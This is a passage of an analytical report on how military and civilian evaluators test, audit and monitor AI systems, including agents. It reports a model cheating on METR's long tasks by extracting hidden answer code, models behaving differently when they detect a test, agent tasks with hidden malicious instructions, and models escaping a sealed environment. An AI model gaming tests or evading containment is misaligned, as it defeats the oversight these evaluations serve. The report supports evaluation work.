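Irregular confirmed that one issue lay behind the break-in cases at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. This makes them much weaker evidence that the newest models are hard to contain than they seemed at first, when they looked like separate failures at several companies. Constantin argues that one badly configured environment shows a problem with managing a supplier, and that the cases would have shown something about what models can do only if four laboratories had lost control of four models. The Hugging Face breach remains separate evidence, because those models escaped from an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

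Suppose each of four military test sites has a 5% chance of leaving its network open in a given year. If different teams build the sites and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one site does so is about 19%, and the chance that all four do is about one in 160,000. If one contractor builds all four to the same design, both chances are close to 5%.

Sharing a contractor can make it less likely that any site fails, and one repair can fix every site. But if the contractor's work does fail, it may fail at every site, and agreement between the sites is much weaker evidence that any of them is right. Matching scores are also weaker evidence when sites share labelled pictures or a test harness, because the sites then share any errors in them.

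An evaluation report should therefore list what its sites share, including networks, data, scoring software and contractors. This is more urgent with Mystic Depot, because the government intends to use one harness across many programmes. A second contractor could rerun a small share of the tests with separately written software and its own labels. This would expose some of the errors the sites share without doubling the cost.

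## What audits of military testing have found

A list of the networks, data and contractors that test sites share is of little use unless an auditor checks it against the records. Auditors can examine the organisation that runs the tests or the system being tested, and each requires very different access. The main recent audits of American military testing come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and all of them examine organisations.

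### Auditing an organisation and auditing a system

Auditors of an organisation check whether it has suitable rules and enough qualified staff, and whether it follows its own plans. Documents, staffing data and interviews are usually enough for this. When auditors examine a system, such as a vehicle detector, they check whether the version that troops have behaves as described in its test report. Documents help here too, but auditors can find out much more with access to the model.

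| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, logs and interviews | Whether the planned tests took place, on which version, and who could change the results | How the model behaves on anything the testers did not record |
| Queries to the model | How the model answers on pictures the auditor chooses, and whether old results repeat | What the model learned from, and failures that those pictures do not trigger |
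| The model's weights and training data | Whether test pictures leaked into training, and which features the model relies on | Behaviour in conditions that neither the data nor the auditor's own trials include |

Queries are less reliable if the company runs the model on its own computers, because the auditor can't be sure that troops received the same version. An auditor who has the weights can check this by computing the file's fingerprint. The auditor can also calculate which small changes to a picture would most alter the model's answer, which finds weaknesses much faster than guessing. An auditor who has the training data can search it for leaked test pictures, while one who has only documents must largely trust the company's records that the training and test pictures are separate.

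Giving an auditor deeper access to a system puts the company's intellectual property and the army's secrets at greater risk, and the auditor needs security-cleared staff who understand machine learning. Even those staff cannot determine a model's failure rate by inspecting its weights. To estimate it, the auditor has to test the model by running trials.

### A skipped test and nine wrong scores

Suppose a test plan calls for 200 trials of a vehicle detector in a forest, 150 by day and 50 at dusk. The final report gives an accuracy of 90% "at the forest site". An auditor compares the plan, the test range's log and the raw scores.

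The log shows that the crew packed up before dusk, so the 90% comes from 135 successes in the 150 daytime trials. According to the raw scores, nine of those successes were misses that someone had counted as hits because the detector found the vehicle a few frames later, which the scoring rules did not allow. The correct daytime figure is 126 out of 150, or 84%.

The auditor has found a skipped test and a misreported result without running the detector. The work can also be quick, since an auditor who rechecks 30 randomly chosen records out of the 150 daytime ones has an 87% chance of finding at least one of the nine false hits.

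The audit can't determine how the detector would have performed in the missing dusk trials. Its score for the full plan would be 63% if it had failed them all and 88% if it had passed them all. Only testing at dusk can narrow that range, and even then the result would apply to only one forest.

A commander can learn even less about performance from a clean audit. A test of a detector that is right half the time will pass the audit if the testers followed the plan and reported the score honestly. Auditors will also miss errors in the answer key if the testers recorded everything else correctly.

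### The rules for testing in December 2025

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the defence department's testing policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and continually asking users for feedback. The auditors visited the main test agencies of the Army, Navy and Air Force, interviewed officials and read documents from eight weapons programmes. They focused on policies rather than guidance because guidance is generally optional.

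The policies for buying software and for meeting urgent needs contained some of these practices. The policies for major weapons and for the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that bypasses many of the usual steps, largely did not. These two routes account for most spending on weapons. Key documents from the programmes did not reflect the practices either. GAO made 13 recommendations, mostly to rewrite the policies. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, but GAO stood by all 13.

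These findings are good evidence about the rules but weak evidence about test quality, because a capable team can test well under a poor policy and a crew can still leave before dusk despite a good one.

GAO wants government testers to have the contractor's digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of the product, but this practice, one of the four, could also reduce their independence. The testers could start work before the first vehicle exists, but they would also inherit the contractor's mistakes. For example, if the virtual forest has no snow on its branches, neither the company nor the government will see the detector fail in those conditions. To keep their technical independence, the testers would first have to check the twin against real trials.

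The audit ran from August 2023 to December 2025. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline testing requirements, months after it had received a draft of the audit. GAO did not assess how these orders would affect the problems it had found, so parts of the audit may have been out of date when it was published.

### DOT&E after the 2025 cuts

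Hegseth had already ordered DOT&E, in a May 2025 memorandum, to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. He said that an internal review had found work that did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency" and that the changes would save $300 million a year, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

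The order reduced the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. According to Military Times, it also ended contractor support within seven days, and the number of posts had risen back to 45 by September 2025. The projected saving comes to more than $3 million for each of the 96 posts originally cut, so most of it must have come from elsewhere, presumably contracts. The order may therefore have affected the office's work more than the loss of civilian posts alone would have.

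Between January and June 2026, GAO reviewed staffing data and documents for *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and interviewed officials, including the action officers who assess individual weapons programmes. These officers said they now had more programmes to assess, or programmes in fields they did not know well. Stopping a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months, and losing secure workspace had made it harder to oversee classified work.

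The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. DOT&E's annual report gives 173 as the number at the end of September 2025, four months after Hegseth's order, although Breaking Defense treats it as the number before the removals. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, ended or merged with another programme, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight.

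The shorter list of programmes did not fully offset the loss of staff. There were about 2.1 programmes per civilian post before the cuts and 3.8 afterwards. This ratio is a rough measure of workload, because it counts administrative posts, leaves out military staff and contractors, and treats a bomber and a radio as equal work.

Oversight of the fast track is even more limited. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Action officers worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law requires for major programmes. The figures do not show how many of the other 95 or so efforts involve learned systems. The services' own test agencies may still test those efforts, but they are less independent of the people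 who want the weapon.

The office's deputy directors used to be senior executives, roughly equal in standing to two-star generals. Lower-grade action officers have taken on those roles as a second job. The office's legal independence hasn't changed, but less senior deputies may find it harder to tell a general that his weapon failed. The reorganisation also closed the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, while new cyber and space units gained staff faster than most of the office.

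GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. It reported no confirmed case, which is only mildly reassuring because undocumented faults are hard for auditors to find. The evidence for the risk comes largely from action officers. They know the work best, but they had watched most of their colleagues leave and may be inclined to describe the effects as serious.

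GAO raised several matters for consideration, including whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee fast-track and classified programmes, and whether the department needs its own store of test data. DOT&E now relies on one managed by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. GAO made no formal recommendations. The department offered only technical comments on the draft, according to GAO's letter to Congress. By May 2026, DOT&E had missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the reorganisation had affected its testing work.

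### The responsible-AI office in October 2026

DOT&E's problems affect all weapons, but a third audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, dealt with AI in particular. It reviewed the defence department's progress on 64 tasks set out in 2022 to put "Responsible AI" into practice, the department's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, from automatic target recognition to AI agents.

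The Chief Digital and AI Office writes guidance and policy, while the services and defence agencies carry them out. The office's Responsible AI Division promotes testing and monitoring, but it is also responsible for removing policy barriers so that the department can adopt AI faster.

The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Two months later, 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete. A working council, where officials from across the department discuss problems with responsible AI, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. Kane and Chaudhry add that the division began building clearer testing processes in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a buyout programme and an order to return to the office.

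The services test the 378 uses of AI, which would be too many for three people. The vacancies are therefore evidence of weak central guidance, but they are little evidence about any particular test. The count of tasks is also crude, because a short memo and a department-wide testing tool each count as one.

GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some of their answers:

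- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

The last answer is the most worrying for learned systems, whose performance can fall as conditions change. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and their staff may not yet have planned for monitoring. The sample is also small. Three out of ten would be compatible with anything from 7% to 65% of all projects even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, which it did not. Most of the ten had taken at least first steps to follow the principles.

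A project that does not align with the principles is not necessarily breaking a rule. The GAO director in charge of the review told NPR that the principles come from a memo, not a binding instruction. The standard is also changing. Under the department's January 2026 AI strategy, responsible AI should use models free from vendor restrictions on lawful military use. A project could therefore better meet the new definition by changing suppliers, without improving its testing.

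The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. There is reason to doubt that it will fully do so, because officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the Chief Digital and AI Office was being restructured. The department had moved that office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025, so the people who promote responsible AI now report to the official in charge of developing technology. In 1983, GAO suspected that a similar arrangement had contributed to unrealistic weapons tests.

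GAO can't compel the department to act. In an earlier audit, GAO recommended that the department decide who should define and identify its AI workforce. The department partly agreed, and GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering it to carry out earlier recommendations of this kind.

### Whether independent testing causes delay

In November 2025, Hegseth defended looser oversight as a risk worth taking for speed, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a good trade only if troops get a useful weapon sooner, and a commander needs some kind of test to know whether the weapon works.

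American weapons programmes are slow. In June 2025, the expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major programmes, up from ten years across 82 programmes in 2019. Programme offices often blame delays on problems that emerged in testing.

GAO disagrees with that diagnosis and calls testing the "canary in the coal mine". Programmes start with optimistic assumptions, including about how the weapon will perform in tests. When the tests reveal faults, costs rise and schedules slip.

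Testing itself delays a programme only by the time spent waiting for the test, running it and reporting the results. If a test in a programme's tenth year finds a fault that takes 18 months to repair, the programme's records will show an 18-month delay "due to testing", but the fault already existed, and soldiers would have discovered it if there had been no test. GAO concedes, however, that traditional testing at the end of development does little to speed up delivery, because engineers learn of faults when they are slow and expensive to fix.

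DOT&E's oversight list stayed about the same size from fiscal 2021 to 2024, while programme schedules grew longer. This suggests that growing oversight did not slow programmes down, but the evidence is weak because the two GAO averages cover different programmes and DOT&E may have demanded more from each one.

The Defense Science Board, which had earlier examined the Patriot shootdowns, published a study of testing in 2024. Congress wanted the study to identify duplicated and low-value work that slows tests down. The board recommended continuous testing, more digital engineering, modern ranges, trained staff and clearer roles for the oversight offices. It also wanted to connect operational testing with training, because people learn much of what they know about a weapon after formal testing ends.

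The board therefore agreed with critics that the present sequence is too slow, but it recommended spreading testing across a weapon's life. It gathered evidence in eleven meetings with test organisations, laboratories and companies, so its advice probably rests more on expert judgment than on measurements of how long testing delays programmes.

Security accreditation, not performance testing, causes the longest recorded delays for AI software. Kane and Chaudhry report that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and that no department decision-maker in a mid-2026 survey reported a time under six months. They do not give the number of respondents. Cutting DOT&E's staff would not shorten this process, because DOT&E doesn't run it.

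Testing delays, however, matter more for AI models than for aircraft. A three-month test takes up a tiny part of an aircraft's thirty years in service, but three-quarters of the useful life of a model that the vendor replaces after four months. Testing that is both fast and independent requires outside evaluators who can start as soon as a version arrives, which takes more staff and equipment than DOT&E now has.

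The 2025 cuts may eventually provide better evidence on whether oversight was causing delay. If it was, programmes that left DOT&E's list should deliver sooner than similar programmes that stayed on it. The comparison will be difficult, because the department changed its buying rules in the same year and some programmes left the list because they had finished testing. Researchers would also need to count faults that appeared after delivery, because delivery times alone would make an untested weapon look like a success.

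### The 2026 defence act and the White House accord

Congress had tried to add capacity for testing AI before most of these findings appeared. The defence act for fiscal 2026 authorised a testing sandbox, a cross-department team to evaluate AI, and a governance subcommittee to settle who is accountable for overseeing it. The subcommittee would address the confusion over responsibilities that GAO has repeatedly found.

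In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had set up none of the three bodies, although every deadline had passed. They were campaigning for funding for these bodies, and outsiders can't easily verify the claim because the department could form a team without announcing it. But the claim is plausible, since the department let its responsible-AI council lapse for months. Funding is another obstacle, because an American defence act can authorise a body but Congress normally funds it through separate legislation.

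The act also directed the department to establish a National Security and Defense AI Institute at a university. The institute's mandate centres on basic research and workforce training, so Kane and Chaudhry do not count it as a substitute for a permanent testing centre.

Separately, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI at the White House in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

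Even a thorough audit of internal controls would mainly establish whether a company followed its own safety procedures. A military buyer would still need to test the company's model on the buyer's own targets and with the buyer's own analysts. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, as companies usually do with their accountants, the auditor will lack financial independence. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could also respond to an awkward audit by withdrawing.

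## How well test results on language models and agents repeat and last

An audit can confirm that testers followed their plan, but a buyer also needs to know whether another evaluator would get the same result and whether that result will hold after the next update. Since 2024, government institutes have compared their results on civilian language models. There is less evidence on how long results last, especially for agents, which are language models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using software tools.

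### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, on public sets of questions. They wanted to compare their methods and expected to learn little about the model, because recent models already score close to the maximum on most of these questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores, in per cent:

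| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School maths problems, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. After sharing code and logs, the institutes traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's answers and to the software that extracted the final answer from the text. Singapore's first result had more than two and a half times as many errors as its corrected one.

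The differences in reading comprehension scores came from deliberate choices about prompting. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two teams gave basic instructions, Singapore's with four examples and Britain's with none. The British and American scores were 9.4 points apart, but their margins of error were only 0.4 and 0.3 points. Those margins did not account for the choice of prompt, so someone who read only one of the results could not have told how much the prompt affected the score.

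All three reading scores are correct, but the American one is a better guide to what the model can do with expert help, and the others may be closer to what a hurried analyst would get. A military evaluator should therefore use the kind of prompts troops will use, or report the range of scores across several prompts. The institutes also discussed registering their methods before a test, which would make it harder to pick the highest-scoring prompt afterwards.

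### Other languages and automated judges

The second joint exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the same members took part in a third exercise, on agents, and that the network published the results in July 2025.

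Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the third exercise in full in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Half of it concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent could pass by refusing to create a fake identity, for example, or by completing a harmless task while ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. One unnamed model passed 46% of the time on average, with rates from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The other averaged 23%.

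Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, while the other institutes helped translate the tasks and judge the results. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about whether several laboratories would get the same score. Differences between languages could come from the model, the translation, the judges or chance. Each model attempted each task once per language, so a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points.

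A high pass rate did not always mean that a model behaved safely. On tasks involving sensitive information, the weaker model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, since its tools also failed more often in that language. They expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of it improved, so a good safety result can stop being valid.

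Two other language models also judged every run. One disagreed with human judges on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, though both were stricter than the human judges in Mandarin. Some judge models passed agents that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which the humans counted as a failure. If a judge wrongly passed a quarter of all tasks and made no other mistake, a true pass rate of 46% would appear as 71%.

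Automated judges make frequent retesting affordable, so evaluators need to check these judges against people in every language tested. People are also an imperfect standard, since the human judges disagreed over borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

### Settings, repeated attempts and broken tasks

The other half of the exercise tested agents on cyber tasks, in which they had to solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. The British, European and Australian teams started from the same settings and then varied them. The choice of tasks affected the scores most. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, whereas prompts had a large effect on reading comprehension in 2024.

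Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on the easier tasks, Model E's average score fell by 39%, while Model F changed little, perhaps because its other settings already limited randomness. (The report's summary swaps the two names, but the detailed results show that Model E declined.) Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before the full test, which is sensible when nobody can predict which setting will matter.

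Even with identical settings, the agents often failed at tasks they had solved before. In ten attempts at each of the 79 easier tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 tasks, and Model E did so on 39. Results therefore depend heavily on the scoring rule, since an agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The 89% figure is relevant to a defender whose enemy can keep trying, and the 20% figure to a commander who will use the agent's answer once.

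Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both agents failed it every time. A military network sealed off from the internet could easily create the same problem.

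A more capable agent might have worked around these faults. But three laboratories that run the same broken task can agree exactly on a score that is too low.

### Whether cheating counts as success

METR (2026) found a much larger scoring effect in June, when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a person. It is not how long the model can keep running.

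The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

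Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards the five tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, so a few scoring decisions can change the estimate a lot.

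For most military purchases, counting cheating as failure is the right rule, because a commander wants the task done within the limits he set. But attempts to cheat are also evidence of what an agent may do when a task is hard, so the report should list them separately. Two evaluators with the same rule could still disagree if one is better at detecting cheating, or if they give the agent different instructions. METR thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

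METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to review and approve the post before it was published. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not alter its conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR lacked full managerial independence. METR also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

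### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Even a result that several laboratories can repeat today may not describe the system next month. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined this problem for agents that help commanders to plan and direct operations. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, which they put into four groups:

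| Group | What testers assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe the range of behaviour in advance | The agent works out its own sequence of actions |
| Specifiability | Testers can list the inputs | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected systems are known and fixed | Users can add tools or other agents later |
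| Stability | Repeated trials come from the same stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory may carry over |
| Stability | Evidence holds until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent changes its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass one another unpredictable text |
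| Supervisability | A person can notice a problem and stop it | The agent may act too fast or too opaquely |

Several of these problems also affect older systems. An image model can lose accuracy in a new place even if the model hasn't changed, and a missile crew may not have time to question its software. Agents are more difficult because they can have all eight problems at once.

Richard and colleagues think that, of the parts of an assurance case, agents most weaken the argument that links the test results to the claim. The test may be sound and the claim clear, but the tested system no longer matches the one in service closely enough for the results to support the claim. They cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) as an example of failed composition. An attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, but less than 3% of the time with either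 model alone. The experiment shows that passing two components separately can give false confidence in the pair, although it did not test a command system.

Richard and colleagues argue that evaluators can still support narrower claims, provided that the methods for testing them mature:

- The agent works acceptably in one defined role, under stated conditions.
- Its whole sequence of actions was acceptable, as well as its final answer.
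- Software checks certain dangerous actions against fixed rules and blocks any that break them.
- Results vary from run to run by no more than a stated amount.

"It produces good plans" is far too broad a claim to make about a planning agent. An evaluator might be able to show that the agent drafts supply plans for one brigade using three approved databases, that it cannot send orders, and that its estimated delivery times seldom differ by more than a day between repeated runs. If the brigade connects a fourth database, the evaluator has to reconsider these findings.

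Checking the whole sequence often requires another model to judge the agent's logs, and these judges have weaknesses besides being too lenient. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They recommend using these judges to find cases worth examining rather than to certify a system.

### A change of watch at sea

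In one of the paper's five scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. It combines radar, airborne surveillance, underwater sensors and allied reports. When something is unclear, it chooses on its own which source to query. It also keeps a record of what happened on earlier watches, so a new officer does not have to start again.

Suppose an agent is tracking a fishing boat at night when the boat disappears behind an island. An hour later, a contact of similar size appears on the other side. The agent infers that this is the same boat and stores the conclusion. The morning officer sees a fishing boat on the screen, with nothing to show that the label is a guess. If the contact is really a patrol vessel, the agent may interpret its later movements as fishing.

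No engineer has changed the software, so the records still show the version that passed its test. But the evaluators may have tested the system with an empty memory, and it now has weeks of observations and guesses stored. Erasing the memory at every watch would bring the system closer to the tested one but would also remove the continuity that made it useful.

Testing the agent beforehand is also difficult, because if testers jam one radar to measure the effect, the agent may consult another ship or an ally. A good result could mean that the agent copes well with jamming, or only that a helpful source happened to be available that day. The testers need a record of every source the agent consulted, and they should repeat the trial with different sources available.

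Richard and colleagues suggest marking each stored item with its source, so that an officer or auditor can separate observations from inferences. Corrections must also reach every copy, because changing the label on the screen does little good if another agent has already used "fishing boat" in its own summary.

They also describe a frozen twin, a copy of the system as it was when it passed. Operators periodically give both versions the same sample of live data and compare the answers. Suppose two fresh copies normally disagree on 5% of contacts because of random variation. If the fielded system and its twin disagreed on 6% of 200 contacts, the difference could easily be due to chance. A rate above about 8% would be unlikely to occur by chance, assuming the contacts are independent.

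When the fielded system and its twin disagree about a contact, someone still has to check which is right, and at sea a ship's true identity may take days to establish. The fielded system is supposed to differ somewhat, because its memory contains useful information that the twin lacks.

### What the review cannot show

The paper is a preprint review. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, and did not measure how often a military agent fails. The naval scenario is an illustration, and many of the remedies come from other preprints, with nobody having tried them under command-and-control conditions. The figure of 240 practices measures how widely the researchers searched, not how many practices failed.

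Public documents may also make military testing look worse than it is. Armed forces may have better methods in classified programmes, and good testers adapt in ways that official manuals do not record. The researchers interviewed about a dozen experts to put the documents in context, but they found these experts through personal contacts. They also did not assess ways to restore effective human supervision, which may matter most when an agent recommends targets.

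### Thirty days from release to use

American policy allows little time to find such problems. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the defence department's January 2026 strategy set the 30-day target for adopting newly released frontier models but left the method to later guidance. The Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on 5 June, repeated the target and called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

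There is a serious case for approving new models quickly, beyond the risk that a vendor replaces a model before it is approved. A new model may make fewer mistakes or resist attacks better than the older one troops use while they wait. Early use also produces evidence that no laboratory can, as Richard and colleagues accept.

These arguments favour starting quickly with limited uses, but they are much weaker reasons to give a new model an important role in targeting after 30 days. A month is enough for thousands of automated runs, but probably too short to recruit analysts, train them and watch how their habits change. A fixed deadline also applies equally to a model that summarises maintenance records and one that ranks targets. Kane and Chaudhry argue that competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a capability, not on fielding the most advanced system first. They therefore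 consider it harder to build the workforce and infrastructure for wide adoption than to remove barriers.

The workload has also grown. On 1 May, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the department increased the number of frontier AI vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each releases a new version every four months, evaluators will have 24 versions to test a year, while the offices responsible are short of staff. NSPM-11 also requires the department to end contracts with companies that restrict how it may use their technology. Each time the department changes supplier, evaluators have to gather most of the test evidence again.

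In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. Richard and colleagues quote the department's commitment to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The department therefore accepts the need for evidence, but the 30-day target makes that evidence harder to collect.

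### Retesting after an update

The simplest check on an update is a regression test, in which evaluators repeat old tasks to see whether the new version has become worse at any of them. With agents, a single run of each version is misleading. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks. Even if an update changes nothing, the old version will solve about ten tasks that the new one fails, and about ten others will appear to improve.

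Evaluators therefore need many runs, and they need to decide beforehand how much decline they will accept. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75%, they need about 1,100 independent runs of each version. That many runs are feasible on a computer, and a common test harness such as the proposed Mystic Depot could make them routine. Evaluators cannot feasibly repeat field exercises that often, so field trials should concentrate on what the update is most likely to have changed.

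A long run of perfect trials sets an upper limit on the failure rate only for the version that completed them. Some evidence about other parts of the system can carry over to a new version. For instance, if a separate program blocks the agent from sending orders, the proof that the block works still holds after the language model is replaced, provided that the agent still has no other way to send them. Evaluators would need to repeat tests of the plans and of whether staff notice mistakes, because the new version's mistakes may look different.

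Richard and colleagues point to medical devices as an example of how to speed this up. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on a limited range of changes and how they will check them. An army could similarly let a vendor release a fix to a map display after a short test, but require a full evaluation before the vendor replaces the underlying model. Adding an agent to a team should also require re-evaluating the whole team, even if the new agent passed on its own.

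### Monitoring and expiry dates

Retesting after updates misses undeclared changes, such as those in the naval agent's memory. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so even a repeatable score may not reflect how they act in service. Evaluators therefore need evidence from use in service. They can record which tools an agent uses, how often it repeats itself, which sources it consults and how often operators reject its advice, then compare these records with a baseline from the original test.

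Monitoring software should compare an agent's behaviour with a fixed baseline. If the software continually updates the baseline, a slow decline can become part of it and never trigger an alarm. Even a good monitor mainly detects change, so an agent that has misidentified a certain kind of boat since its first day will look stable. People therefore have to check a sample of the agent's answers against later information.

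Kane and Chaudhry claim that nobody, inside or outside Maven, can say how many of its identifications were correct during the 2026 campaign against Iran. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the relevant records may be secret. If it is true, thousands of uses in combat have produced very little evidence about accuracy. A modest remedy would be to save the images and model version for a random sample of identifications and have analysts review the images later without seeing Maven's answers.

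Monitoring also takes time and money, and a check that runs before each action can slow the agent down. It makes sense to put the strictest checks on actions that are hard to reverse, and to review routine summaries afterwards.

An expiry date limits how long a commander may rely on old results. For the naval agent, a test certificate might list the model version, the permitted sensors and the region, and expire after 90 days. It would expire sooner if engineers replaced the model, the ship moved to a different region or disagreement with the frozen twin exceeded the agreed limit. A named officer would then decide whether to renew the approval, restrict the system or switch it off.

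The 90-day limit in this example is arbitrary, as most real limits would be at first. According to Richard and colleagues, a primary unresolved issue is how much change should trigger a new evaluation. A limit that is too strict will cause false alarms, which will interrupt a useful system and which crews may learn to ignore, while a loose one will keep the certificate valid after its evidence is out of date. Evaluators could begin with short periods and extend them if repeated tests show little change.

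Commanders will also want to extend an expired approval during a war, when the system is most useful. They may have good reason to, especially if the alternative is an overworked staff with no software. A sensible rule would allow a short extension, with tighter limits on what the agent may do and a record of who accepted the risk. But under current American policy, the Barrier Removal Board could waive the expiry rule itself unless Congress put it into law.
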